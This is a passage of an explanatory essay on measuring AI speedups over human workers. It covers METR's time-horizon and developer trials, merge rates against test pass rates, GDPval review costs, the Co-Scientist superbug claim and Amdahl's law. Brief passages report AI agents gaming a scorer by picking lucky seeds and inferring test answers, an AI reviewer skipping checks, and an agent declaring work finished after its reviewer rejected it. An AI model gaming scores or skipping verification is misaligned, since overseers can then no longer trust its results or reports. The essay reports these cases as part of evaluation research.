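A description can also contain too little, which makes the AI look slow because it has to find information the employee already has. Suppose a manager writes, "Fix the rounding problem the client complained about." An employee who was on the call with the client fixes it in 15 minutes. The AI spends 35 minutes finding out which of several rounding routines the client meant and 5 minutes on the repair, so its speedup is 0.4. If the employee spends one minute naming the routine, the AI needs only the 5 minutes for the repair, and the speedup is 2.5 with her minute included.

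METR avoids this problem in its time-horizon tests by generally giving the people and the AI the same instructions. The problem recurs when someone compares the AI's result with the time taken by a maintainer, who knows things about the project that the instructions don't include. If a company's AI agents can read its notes of client calls, an evaluator who tests them without those notes will underestimate the speedup.

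### Passing tests and being good enough to merge

Most coding benchmarks score a solution by running tests on it. Before maintainers merge a change into a project's official code, they also look for documentation, new tests, consistent formatting and code that other people can maintain.

In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR ran the agent's code against tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. The agent was not shown these tests, and METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. The agent's code passed in 38% of runs.

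METR staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, and none was good enough to merge. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four mergeable, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on an average issue. This estimate is rough and comes from people who had not written the original code.

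The maintainers' 1.3 hours (78 minutes) covers everything needed for a merge. Suppose a maintainer spends 26 of those minutes on documentation, tests and formatting, and the agent takes 10 minutes to write code that passes the tests.

| What each side produces | Human time | AI time, with any repair | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: mergeable code; AI: code that passes tests | 78 min | 10 min | 7.8 |
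| Both: mergeable code | 78 min | 36 min | 2.2 |
| Both: code that passes tests | 52 min | 10 min | 5.2 |

In the first row, the AI gets credit for 26 minutes of work that it did not do. The second row suits a firm that maintains its software for years, and the third suits someone who wants a quick prototype.

For most of the tasks behind METR's time horizons, the human baseliners had to reach the same automatic target as the AI, so both were held to the same standard. But the human times therefore measure how long people took to produce work that passes an automatic check. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily produce work that a maintainer would accept from a colleague who spent eight hours on it.

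The quality standard may also help explain why the models did much worse in METR's own repository than the maintainers' times predicted. Maintainers graded the work there, which is a stricter standard than the tests used on the 18 issues. On those issues, the maintainers' times predicted the result quite well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, which implies a 43% success rate on a 1.3-hour task (with β set to 1), close to the observed 38%. Missing context could explain some of the difference too, because it matters less on longer issues like these 18.

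In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The patches came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. On average, the share of issues for which the maintainers would merge the AI's patch was about 24 percentage points lower than the share for which the patch passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed.

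A gap between passing tests and being mergeable can shorten a model's time horizon or eliminate it. If a maintainer would reject half of a model's passing solutions at every task length, the model's merge rate could never rise above 50%, so it would have no 50% horizon for mergeable work, however long its horizon for passing tests.

All five models are more than a year old, and today's agents may write cleaner code. The merge rate improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but METR considers this only weak evidence of a growing gap. The difference was not significant at the usual 5% level, and it shrank by more than half when METR kept only the models that were the best when released.

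### Holding AI to a higher standard than people

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, which compares the models with those human patches instead of with a 100% acceptance rate. A model with a 34% merge rate, for example, gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Without this adjustment, the average gap between tests and maintainers would have been 35 points instead of 24.

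A speedup needs the same correction. A comparison uses two standards if it counts an AI's patch as finished only when a fresh reviewer accepts it, but counts a human's patch as finished when its author submits it. If the human's patch also has a 32% chance of rejection, and each rejection adds as much time as writing the patch again, the human time rises from 78 minutes to 115.

The AI models also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after the reviewer comments. For this reason, METR says the study does not reveal a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Suppose an agent writes a patch in 10 minutes, the reviewer asks for documentation, and the agent adds it in 5. Under a one-attempt rule, the patch fails and there is no speedup to report. If the agent may revise its work as people do, it takes 15 minutes in total. Compared with a human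 time of 78 minutes, that is a 5.2-fold speedup, excluding review time.

Some work doesn't need to be mergeable. METR notes that stdlib-js and hypothesis have hundreds of contributors and unusually high standards. A biologist who writes a script to process one batch of measurements probably won't document it. If the script takes her an hour and an AI produces an equally good one in 5 minutes, the speedup is 12. An evaluator who adds 25 minutes for documentation and formatting to the AI's time but not to hers would report a speedup of 2.

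Tests could also be unfair to AI by rejecting good code that works differently from the human solution. This seems to be rare on SWE-bench Verified, whose makers had people check the tests. When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues.

### Two days against ten years

In February 2025, Google gave scientists at Imperial College London early access to Co-Scientist, a system in which several AI agents propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported the result and put the scientists' time at a decade. Ten years divided by two days is a speedup of about 1,800 times.

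The scientists, led by José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa, study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that carry genes for antibiotic resistance from one species of bacteria to another. They had discovered that these elements get into so many species by using tails from different phages (viruses that infect bacteria). The tails determine which bacteria the elements can enter. The team had not yet published this result when Co-Scientist proposed it as its top hypothesis.

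The decade included far more than thinking of a hypothesis. The BBC reports that proving the result took several of those years. Levey reports in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team had been pondering the topic for over ten years. Dias da Costa told him that scientists spend much of their time finding the right question, designing experiments and following dead ends. Co-Scientist did none of the laboratory work, and people knew its answer was right only because the team had already done that work.

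Co-Scientist also started with a well-chosen question. The research goal, printed in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), was to find a mechanism that explains how the same cf-PICI can occur in different species, and to explain why this is easy for cf-PICIs but not for related elements. Somebody had to notice that contrast before anyone could ask about it. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the models received the question, the introduction and the list of references from Dias da Costa's study.

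The papers available to the system included the team's own 2023 paper on how these elements take phage tails to spread. At the time, the scientists believed that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later learned that the elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system therefore already had access to the central idea, and it may have found the answer partly because it overlooked a limit that the scientists had taken for granted. That is still useful for an assistant to do, but it is a much smaller step than the headline suggests.

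Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) still write that the system needed "just two days" and had "only minimal background information" in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the journal version of Google's paper. Both statements can be true, but a short prompt written by an expert can contain the result of years of work.

The Imperial team told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years. Suppose that proving it took four of the project's ten years. If the AI had spent the first two days producing the hypothesis, the project would have taken four years and two days, a speedup of about 2.5. That would be a very large gain for a research group, but the speedup in the headline is about 700 times larger.

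Even this assumes that the group would have known which hypothesis to test. Co-Scientist proposed five, and the right one was first. If it had been last and each wrong one had taken a year to rule out, the project would have taken eight years. Levey explains that the team chose a question with a known answer because checking new answers could have taken years. That was a sensible test, but a single case can't show how often the top hypothesis is right. On 11 other research problems, experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this is close to the 2.5 that random ranking would give.

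For a fair comparison, Google could give the same question and papers to microbiologists from other laboratories who had not heard of the result, and ask each for five ranked hypotheses. If a typical specialist found the answer in a 40-hour working week, the speedup would be 3.5 by the calendar (seven days against two) but less than 1 in hours of work (40 against the AI's 48). If none of the specialists found it, a speedup figure could not describe what the AI had done. One of the AI's other hypotheses had in fact never occurred to Penadés's team, who then began working on it.

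The developers of Robin, another AI system for biological research, make a better-matched comparison because they leave laboratory work out of both sides. They report that Robin cuts the "cognitive labour" of a discovery cycle from an estimated 872–937 human hours to under two, according to Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine. The speedup is still more than 430-fold, but the human time is assumed.

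### Building something for the second time

Similar headlines appear when an AI quickly rebuilds software that took people a long time to make. Suppose five engineers spend a year, or 10,000 working hours, on a tool that distributes jobs among a company's computers. They try two designs that fail, argue about a third, wait for other departments to approve it, and make it reliable enough for daily use. One of them then gives an AI agent a one-page description of the final design, and an hour later she has a working prototype.

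She can truthfully say that the AI built in an hour what took her team a year. But her page contains the decisions that took the team most of that year to reach, and a prototype doesn't have to be reliable enough for daily use. To find the speedup, the company should give the same page to an engineer outside the team and ask for the same prototype. If he takes 80 hours, the speedup is 80-fold. The comparison with 10,000 hours would be fair only if the AI had started where the team did, with a vague complaint about slow jobs, and finished with a tool the company could rely on.

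Cotra calls the C compiler that AI agents built for Anthropic in early 2026 a "very well-specified" task. C has a published standard that defines what a correct program should do. Good C compilers have also existed for decades, so a builder can run the same program through an old compiler and the new one and compare the results. The people who designed C and wrote the first compilers had neither a published standard nor an older C compiler to check against.

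A human engineer building a C compiler today would have both, so Cotra's estimate of weeks or months for one person is the right kind of comparison, although the figure is an assumption. The decades of work behind an established compiler such as GCC would be the wrong comparison because they include inventing techniques that are now in textbooks, supporting many kinds of processor and making the compiled programs run fast. The same applies to Cotra's example of AI porting a giant game. The existing game serves as the specification, so the matching human time is how long an engineer would need to port it, not how long the original developers needed to create it.

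AI agents seem able to complete much longer tasks when the specification is good. Cotra judges that in March 2026 agents already had a time horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, compared with about 12 hours on METR's less precisely specified ones. Some of this gap, a factor of at least eight, may come from the choice of examples, since people publicize the projects that succeed.

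Cotra also notes that the agents did not do these projects perfectly, so the human time should be measured to the same level of imperfection. Suppose an AI system takes 50 hours to produce a compiler that handles 95% of a large set of test programs. An engineer with the same standard and the same tests reaches 95% after 300 hours and 99.9% after 1,500, because the last few failures are the hardest to fix. The speedup at the level the AI reached is 300 divided by 50, or 6. Dividing the engineer's full 1,500 hours by 50 would give 30, but that figure includes the engineer's time on the hardest part of the job, which the AI did not do.

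## What is counted as AI time, and at what budget

An engineer who gives a job to an AI still has to check the result and, if it is no good, do the job herself. A speedup figure that leaves out this work is misleading even if the human baseline time is exactly right.

### The time that delegation takes

Suppose a person tries the AI once, reviews the result and starts again by hand if it is unusable. The expected time is

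T = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the AI's running time, R is the review time, w is the AI's success rate, and H is the time a human takes to do the whole job. The speedup is H/T.

Suppose an AI attempts a seven-hour task in 5 minutes with a 40% success rate, and reviewing its work takes an hour. The expected total is 317 minutes, made up of 5 for the attempt, 60 for the review and 0.6 × 420 = 252 for a human to do the task when the AI fails. The speedup is therefore 1.3, whereas counting only the AI's 5 minutes would give 84. A faster AI would hardly help, since even an instantaneous one would leave 312 minutes. An AI that succeeded 80% of the time would cut the total to 149 minutes and raise the speedup to 2.8.

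Delegation saves time only if the success rate is above (M + R)/H, which is 15% here. If a one-hour task still needed an hour of review, delegating it could never save time.

The formula assumes that people discard failed results, but they can often repair them, which makes the speedup larger than the formula implies. It also leaves out the time spent writing instructions and the consequences of errors that the reviewer misses, both of which make the speedup smaller. Repair time may also change as AI improves. METR expects an AI that needs help half as often to fail in more complex ways that take people longer to fix. If failures became half as common but took twice as long to fix, the last term of the formula would stay the same.

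### GDPval's two kinds of speedup

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups with and without review for the same tasks, which come from 44 occupations and include writing legal briefs and nursing care plans. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the human time averages 404 minutes. This time is assumed from reports by the professionals who wrote the tasks, which others in the same occupation checked and sometimes corrected. The review time averages 109 minutes, based on software logs of how long expert graders took. An AI succeeded if the grader preferred its work to the professional's.

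| Model | Success rate | Speedup, AI running time only | Speedup, one try with review and redoing | Speedup, repeated tries with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Ranking these models by running time alone reverses their order of usefulness. GPT-4o has the highest ratio because it finishes soonest, but its success rate is far below the 27% needed to break even, so a professional who used it would lose time. Trying it repeatedly would more than double the length of the job.

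OpenAI's announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), described its models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". It immediately added that these figures cover only running time and computing bills, not human oversight, but it did not give the ratios that include review. The Decoder and Dataconomy repeated the hundredfold figure with the caveat, while Marketing AI Institute's headline, *OpenAI's New Benchmark Shows AI Does Knowledge Work 100X Faster and Cheaper*, omitted it. For GPT-5, the ratio without review is 80 times the ratio with one try and review.

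The 1.12 is probably too low. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) puts GPT-5's speedup in this workflow between 1.12 and 3.56, depending on how much work a rejected draft needs. The upper figure assumes that every draft is usable or takes no time to fix, so almost all the remaining time is review. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts reexamine GPT-5's losing drafts, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Most of the rest were for work that was usable but weaker than the professional's. If professionals redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, the speedup would be about 2.2.

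The comparison also includes review time only for the AI, although a supervisor would often check a professional's work too. Adding 109 minutes of review to the human time raises the speedup from 1.12 to 1.43. The 109 minutes may be too long, because the graders compared at least two pieces of work and wrote down their reasons. However, the formula may overstate the speedup, because about 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing drafts were "catastrophic" and it treats a catastrophic error as only a job to redo.

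OpenAI's next headline figure was that GPT-5.2 produced its GDPval work at more than 11 times the speed of professionals. OpenAI also reported that the model won or tied 70.9% of comparisons. An elevenfold ratio means about 37 minutes of running time. If ties count as successes and the human and review times are unchanged, one try with review gives a speedup of 1.5. The advertised ratio fell by a factor of about eight even though the benefit of delegating rose.

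With running times this long, the speedup in labor depends on what the person does while waiting. If the professional spends the 37 minutes on other work, that speedup is 1.8, although the document is still completed only 1.5 times as fast.

### Time saved by not checking

The easiest way to raise a measured speedup is to skip reviewing the AI's output. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes, a speedup of 2.6. The other reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in 6 minutes, a speedup of 15, with both errors still in the text.

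Lijo finds a real case in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. This is a speedup of 1.44, but it saved only 47 minutes per extra wrong answer. If a wrong answer takes the firm longer than that to discover and undo, the firm would have been better off without the AI.

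Using a second AI as the reviewer would cut the human review time, but AI reviewers can skip checks too. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review draft briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When he told it the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs.

### Who leads depends on the time allowed

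When a task is scored rather than passed or failed, the evaluator must also decide how long the AI and the human may each work. On RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of machine-learning research tasks, agents did better than human experts with small budgets and worse with large ones, as METR (2026) reports in a note on AI research costs.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *PaperBench*. Their agents had to reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch, and the score was the weighted share of requirements met. Eight machine-learning PhD students and graduates attempted four of the papers. OpenAI's o1 led at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still digesting the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours. On three of the papers, they reached 41.4% after 48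 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

When the curves cross, no single speedup describes both sides. The numbers below are invented but have a similar shape.

| Score to reach | Human time | AI time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 hours | 1 hour | 20 |
| 25% | 27 hours | 36 hours | 0.75 |
| 40% | 48 hours | Never reaches it | None |

The top row is relevant to a company that needs a rough first version, but getting a nearly complete reproduction still requires employing a person.

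Later models have moved the crossing point to longer budgets. Anthropic used to give job applicants a test in which they made a program run in fewer clock cycles on a simulated chip. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 cycles in an ordinary session, about the same as the best human result within two hours. With software that let it use more computing power, it reached 1,579 cycles in two hours and 1,487 in 11.5. The best human result with unlimited time was still well ahead. Hume notes that people typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, which leaves them only about an hour to improve the program.

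METR made a similar comparison in July 2026 but set the budget in dollars, because research also uses expensive computing. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements. But after runs costing more than $10,000, METR estimated that people became the better investment at a budget between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. At the human rate, $10,000 buys a 4% improvement, more than any of the agents would achieve for the same money. Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain if the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement.

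These estimates are rough. METR expects agents to eventually stop falling behind on large budgets, and this may already have happened on TasteVal, where Opus 5.5 outperformed the best human attempts. But a person working with an agent may still beat either alone.

There are few comparisons between the newest models and people, and high scores can't replace them. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the reproduction of papers to other sciences. GPT-6 Astra achieved an average partial score of 59% in about six hours, and passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on 13 of 93 tasks. That 59% can't be compared directly with the 41.4% that people scored on PaperBench, because the papers and requirements are different.

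### Agents that stop too soon

A short time budget can also make AI look worse than it is. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks for testing and training other models. Raising Kimi K3's limit from 45 to 180 minutes nearly tripled its score, from 0.184 to 0.541, because the agent had time to test its tasks on the model they were written for and adjust their difficulty. A person given a quarter of the time would probably do badly too.

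A generous budget doesn't help if the agent leaves it unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which agents spent less than half of their budget for AI services. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automatic reviewer rejected the paper. On PaperBench, o1's average score over all 20 papers rose from 13.2% to 24.4% when Starace and colleagues removed its ability to stop early and told it to work step by step. The same change lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%, so an evaluator could make either model look better by choosing the set-up.

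Dividing the same budget differently can also change the result. *Infrathon* (2026) compared one long run with several short runs on six tasks that involved speeding up AI software, using the same total chip time. GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run on every task, while Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three of them. The ranking of the two models can therefore depend on whether the evaluator uses one long run or several short ones.

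### Unequal conditions

Several attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds, but a test or a person has to identify the successful one. In the seven-hour example, five independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of success, have a 92% chance of including at least one success. If an automatic test picks out the good attempt and a person reviews only that one, the speedup rises from 1.3 to 4.3. If the person has to review the attempts in turn until one is acceptable, it rises to 2.4. In either case, extra attempts don't increase the speedup if the AI makes the same mistake every time.

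Anthropic announced that Opus 4.5 had scored higher than any human candidate on a two-hour hiring test. Briefly's *Anthropic has a 2-hour engineering take-home test* reports that the model had several chances at each problem and that Anthropic used its best answer. This favors the AI over any individual applicant. But the best human score was also selected, from about 1,000 people who had taken the test since 2024. The person who set the two-hour record had relied heavily on Claude 4.

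PaperBench's conditions mostly favored the human participants. Each paper had three human attempts, and only the strongest continued after a week, while o1's score was an average of three runs. The participants could use AI assistants. They worked part-time over four weeks, and their timesheets would not include time spent thinking about the problem between sessions. The human score of 41.4% is a good measure of what a strong researcher can reach with AI help, but it is too high as a baseline for a typical researcher without it.

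Anthropic's comparison of AI and human alignment researchers leans the other way. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

| | Human researchers | AI agents |
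|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 9 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Calendar time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Working time | About 112 hours, assuming 8-hour days | 800 hours |
| Methods | Tuned four published methods | Invented their own, with the people's code to start from |
| Best score | 0.23 | 0.97 |

If the people worked eight-hour days, the agents worked seven times as many hours, but the costs are much closer. The agents cost about $18,000 including computing, while the people's 112 hours would cost $16,800 before computing at METR's rate of $150 an hour. A laboratory with $18,000 to spend on this problem would have done far better with the agents.

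But the result can't be used to calculate a speedup, because the people never reached 0.97 and nobody knows how long they would have needed. They were also setting a benchmark for their own agents, not trying to invent something new. Setting a benchmark gives a researcher less reason to persist than a contest or a job application does. To measure the speedup, Anthropic could give outside researchers the same starting code, let them develop new methods, and record how long each side takes to pass the same scores.

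The agents could also submit answers for scoring without limit. Some used this to pick random seeds that happened to score well or to work out the correct answers to individual test questions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company disqualified the cheating it detected. The best method also worked on new data, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, so the agents had found more than tricks for one test. But when Anthropic tried an agent's method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no significant improvement. Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, which makes it unusually well suited to automation.

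### From a task to a job

Even a fair speedup on a task doesn't carry over to the whole job. Suppose AI makes 30% of a person's work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Twelve hours of a 40-hour week shrink to 1.2, so the week's work takes 29.2 hours and the overall speedup is 1.37. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the overall speedup is

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

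This is Amdahl's law, which computer designers use when only some parts of a machine get faster. With p at 30%, even infinitely fast AI would give an overall speedup of only 1.43 times.

When AI greatly speeds up some tasks, the law makes an error in the size of that speedup matter less than an error in the share of work those tasks fill. If tasks like GDPval's fill 30% of an accountant's week, GPT-5's ratio of 90 gives an overall speedup of 1.42, while its ratio of 1.12 with review included gives 1.03. Raising the ratio from 90 to 327 would add less than 0.01. OpenAI notes in its announcement that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down, so the remaining 70% may be the hardest part for AI.

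The share must be measured against the time work took before AI. If the accountant instead spends 30% of her week on AI-assisted work now, and AI makes that work ten times faster, her 12 hours replace 120 hours by hand. Adding her other 28 hours gives 148 hours of work at the old pace, a speedup of 3.7 instead of 1.37. This calculation is the right one for a survey that asks people what share of their time they spend using AI, but it gives a realistic gain only if they would otherwise have done all that work by hand.

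## What the same person would have done without AI

When AI assists a person, the human baseline is what the same person would have done, and how fast, if AI had not been available. This counterfactual can't be observed. For example, a developer who has fixed a bug with AI can't then fix it for the first time without AI.

Researchers can ask people to forecast how much time AI will save, ask them afterwards how much it saved, or have them do randomly chosen tasks without AI and compare the times. METR's 2025 trial used all three methods with the same developers. The developers expected AI to speed them up and later believed that it had, but the measured times showed that it had slowed them down.

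### METR's 2025 trial

For the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues that needed fixing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour and had them record their screens.

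The trial ran from February to June 2025. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated a cut of 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Becker and colleagues also gave a detailed description of the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, whose predictions of the result were even further off.

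| Source of the comparison | Time with AI for a job that takes 100 minutes without it | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 min | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 min | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 min | 1.32 |
| Developers' recollection | 80 min | 1.25 |
| Randomized control group | 119 min | 0.84 |

A company that had only surveyed these developers could have announced that AI made them 25% faster, which is equivalent to taking 20% less time. The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the true slowdown could have been very small, but a 20% saving is far outside the interval.

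Even a randomized baseline needs some adjustment. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and on average they took 34% longer than the tasks without AI. To compare tasks of equal difficulty, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, made before the coin flip. β is the effect of AI on the logarithm of T. A β of about 0.17 corresponds to 19% more time.

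The forecasts were good enough for this purpose, with a correlation with the actual times of 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about whether AI would help.

The developers were free to stop using the AI, so the slowdown probably lasted because they did not notice it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and in the recordings they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding the changes and starting again by hand.

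The developers could also have taken longer with AI because it led them to do more on each task. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The slowdown was also smaller among developers who said their tasks had grown than among those who said theirs had not.

### A control group that nobody wants to join

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) announced that the results were unreliable and that METR would have to change its method.

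| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

A negative number means tasks took less time with AI. Both newer intervals include zero. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) warned that people were nevertheless sharing the −18% as a finding that AI boosts productivity by 18%.

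METR had trouble with the control group because developers did not want to work without AI. More of them than before refused to take part, which would have meant doing half their work without it. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

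A single missing task of this kind can hide most of the speedup. Suppose a developer has nine jobs that take 2 hours each by hand, on which AI saves 4%, and one job that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If she submits only the nine, the trial will measure a saving of 4%. If she submits all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 19.3, a saving of 49%. A regression on logarithms, like the one METR used in 2025, gives a 20-hour task no more weight than a 2-hour one, but it would still estimate a saving of 23% across all ten.

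Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they have to work by hand, the remaining control tasks are too easy and the measured unaided time is too short. Because of the refusals and the withheld tasks, METR thinks its new estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup.

METR believes that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. Its belief rests largely on conversations with participants, a kind of evidence that was very misleading in the first trial. METR was less cautious in its progress report for the same months, where it said the new data suggested that recent models speed developers up materially.

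The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One of its 16 developers wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had not submitted tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI. He also left out large, open-ended work, where he thought AI might have helped more. Nobody knows how much of the 19% slowdown would have remained if the trial had included such tasks.

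### Other ways to get a control group

Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from holding tasks back from the study. Paradis, Grey and colleagues did this with 96 Google engineers in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). Their best estimate was that AI cut the time spent on the task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. But the engineers would not have chosen this task themselves, so the result doesn't show how much AI helps with their normal work. People who dislike working without AI can also still refuse to join.

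METR has considered paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from choosing tasks according to how much AI helps, but it would probably drive away even more of the keenest AI users. In its November 2026 pilot, METR gave the control group an older AI model so that no one had to work without AI.

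Researchers can also use companies that have not yet adopted AI as the control group, so nobody has to give up AI for the study. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. This method compares how output changes at firms that have just adopted the tools with how it changes over the same months at firms that haven't. The comparison is fair only if output at the early adopters would otherwise have changed as it did at the other firms, which may not be true if firms adopt AI when they are about to expand.

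Chen and Stratton found that AI raised coding productivity but that total software output rose by less. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A trial that times individual developers can miss this, because the extra reviewing falls on their colleagues.

### Which of the two times people get wrong

A person who says that AI saves her an hour could be overestimating how long the work takes without AI or underestimating how long it takes with it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) separated these errors in a preregistered study, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*. They had 401 American adults forecast how long 24 short tasks would take, such as naming ten Olympic medalists or summarizing an article. Another 836 did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in a chat window.

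The forecasts of unaided time were accurate to within about 3 seconds on average. People expected AI to save them 68 seconds per task, but tasks done with AI took 58 seconds longer than forecast, which eliminated most of the expected saving. Overall, the times with and without AI did not differ significantly, although AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks.

The unaided forecasts were accurate partly by luck. People underestimated the time needed for information-processing tasks by 29 seconds and overestimated it for writing tasks by 24 seconds, so the errors nearly cancelled out.

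Participants who used AI rated the work 0.6 points less effortful on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suspect that people mistake an easier task for a faster one. That could also explain why 69% of the developers in METR's first trial kept using Cursor afterwards, even though it had apparently slowed them down.

A newer model would not necessarily remove the illusion on such tasks. GPT-4o needed only about 3 seconds to respond, and people spent the rest of the time writing the prompt and dealing with the answer. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but they took almost two minutes longer with it because its explanations were long and hard to follow.

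These results suggest that researchers who can't get a control group could compromise by measuring the time with AI and asking people to forecast only the unaided time. In this study, that would have come close to the right answer. It may not work for longer projects. Naming ten medalists is easy to imagine, but few people can say how long they would need to build a program by hand if they have never built one like it. Developers who no longer work without AI will also gradually lose the experience they need to make good forecasts.

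### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Even a perfect estimate of the unaided time can overstate what AI contributes. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. It also asked three questions about value, including how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. The median answers to those questions were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

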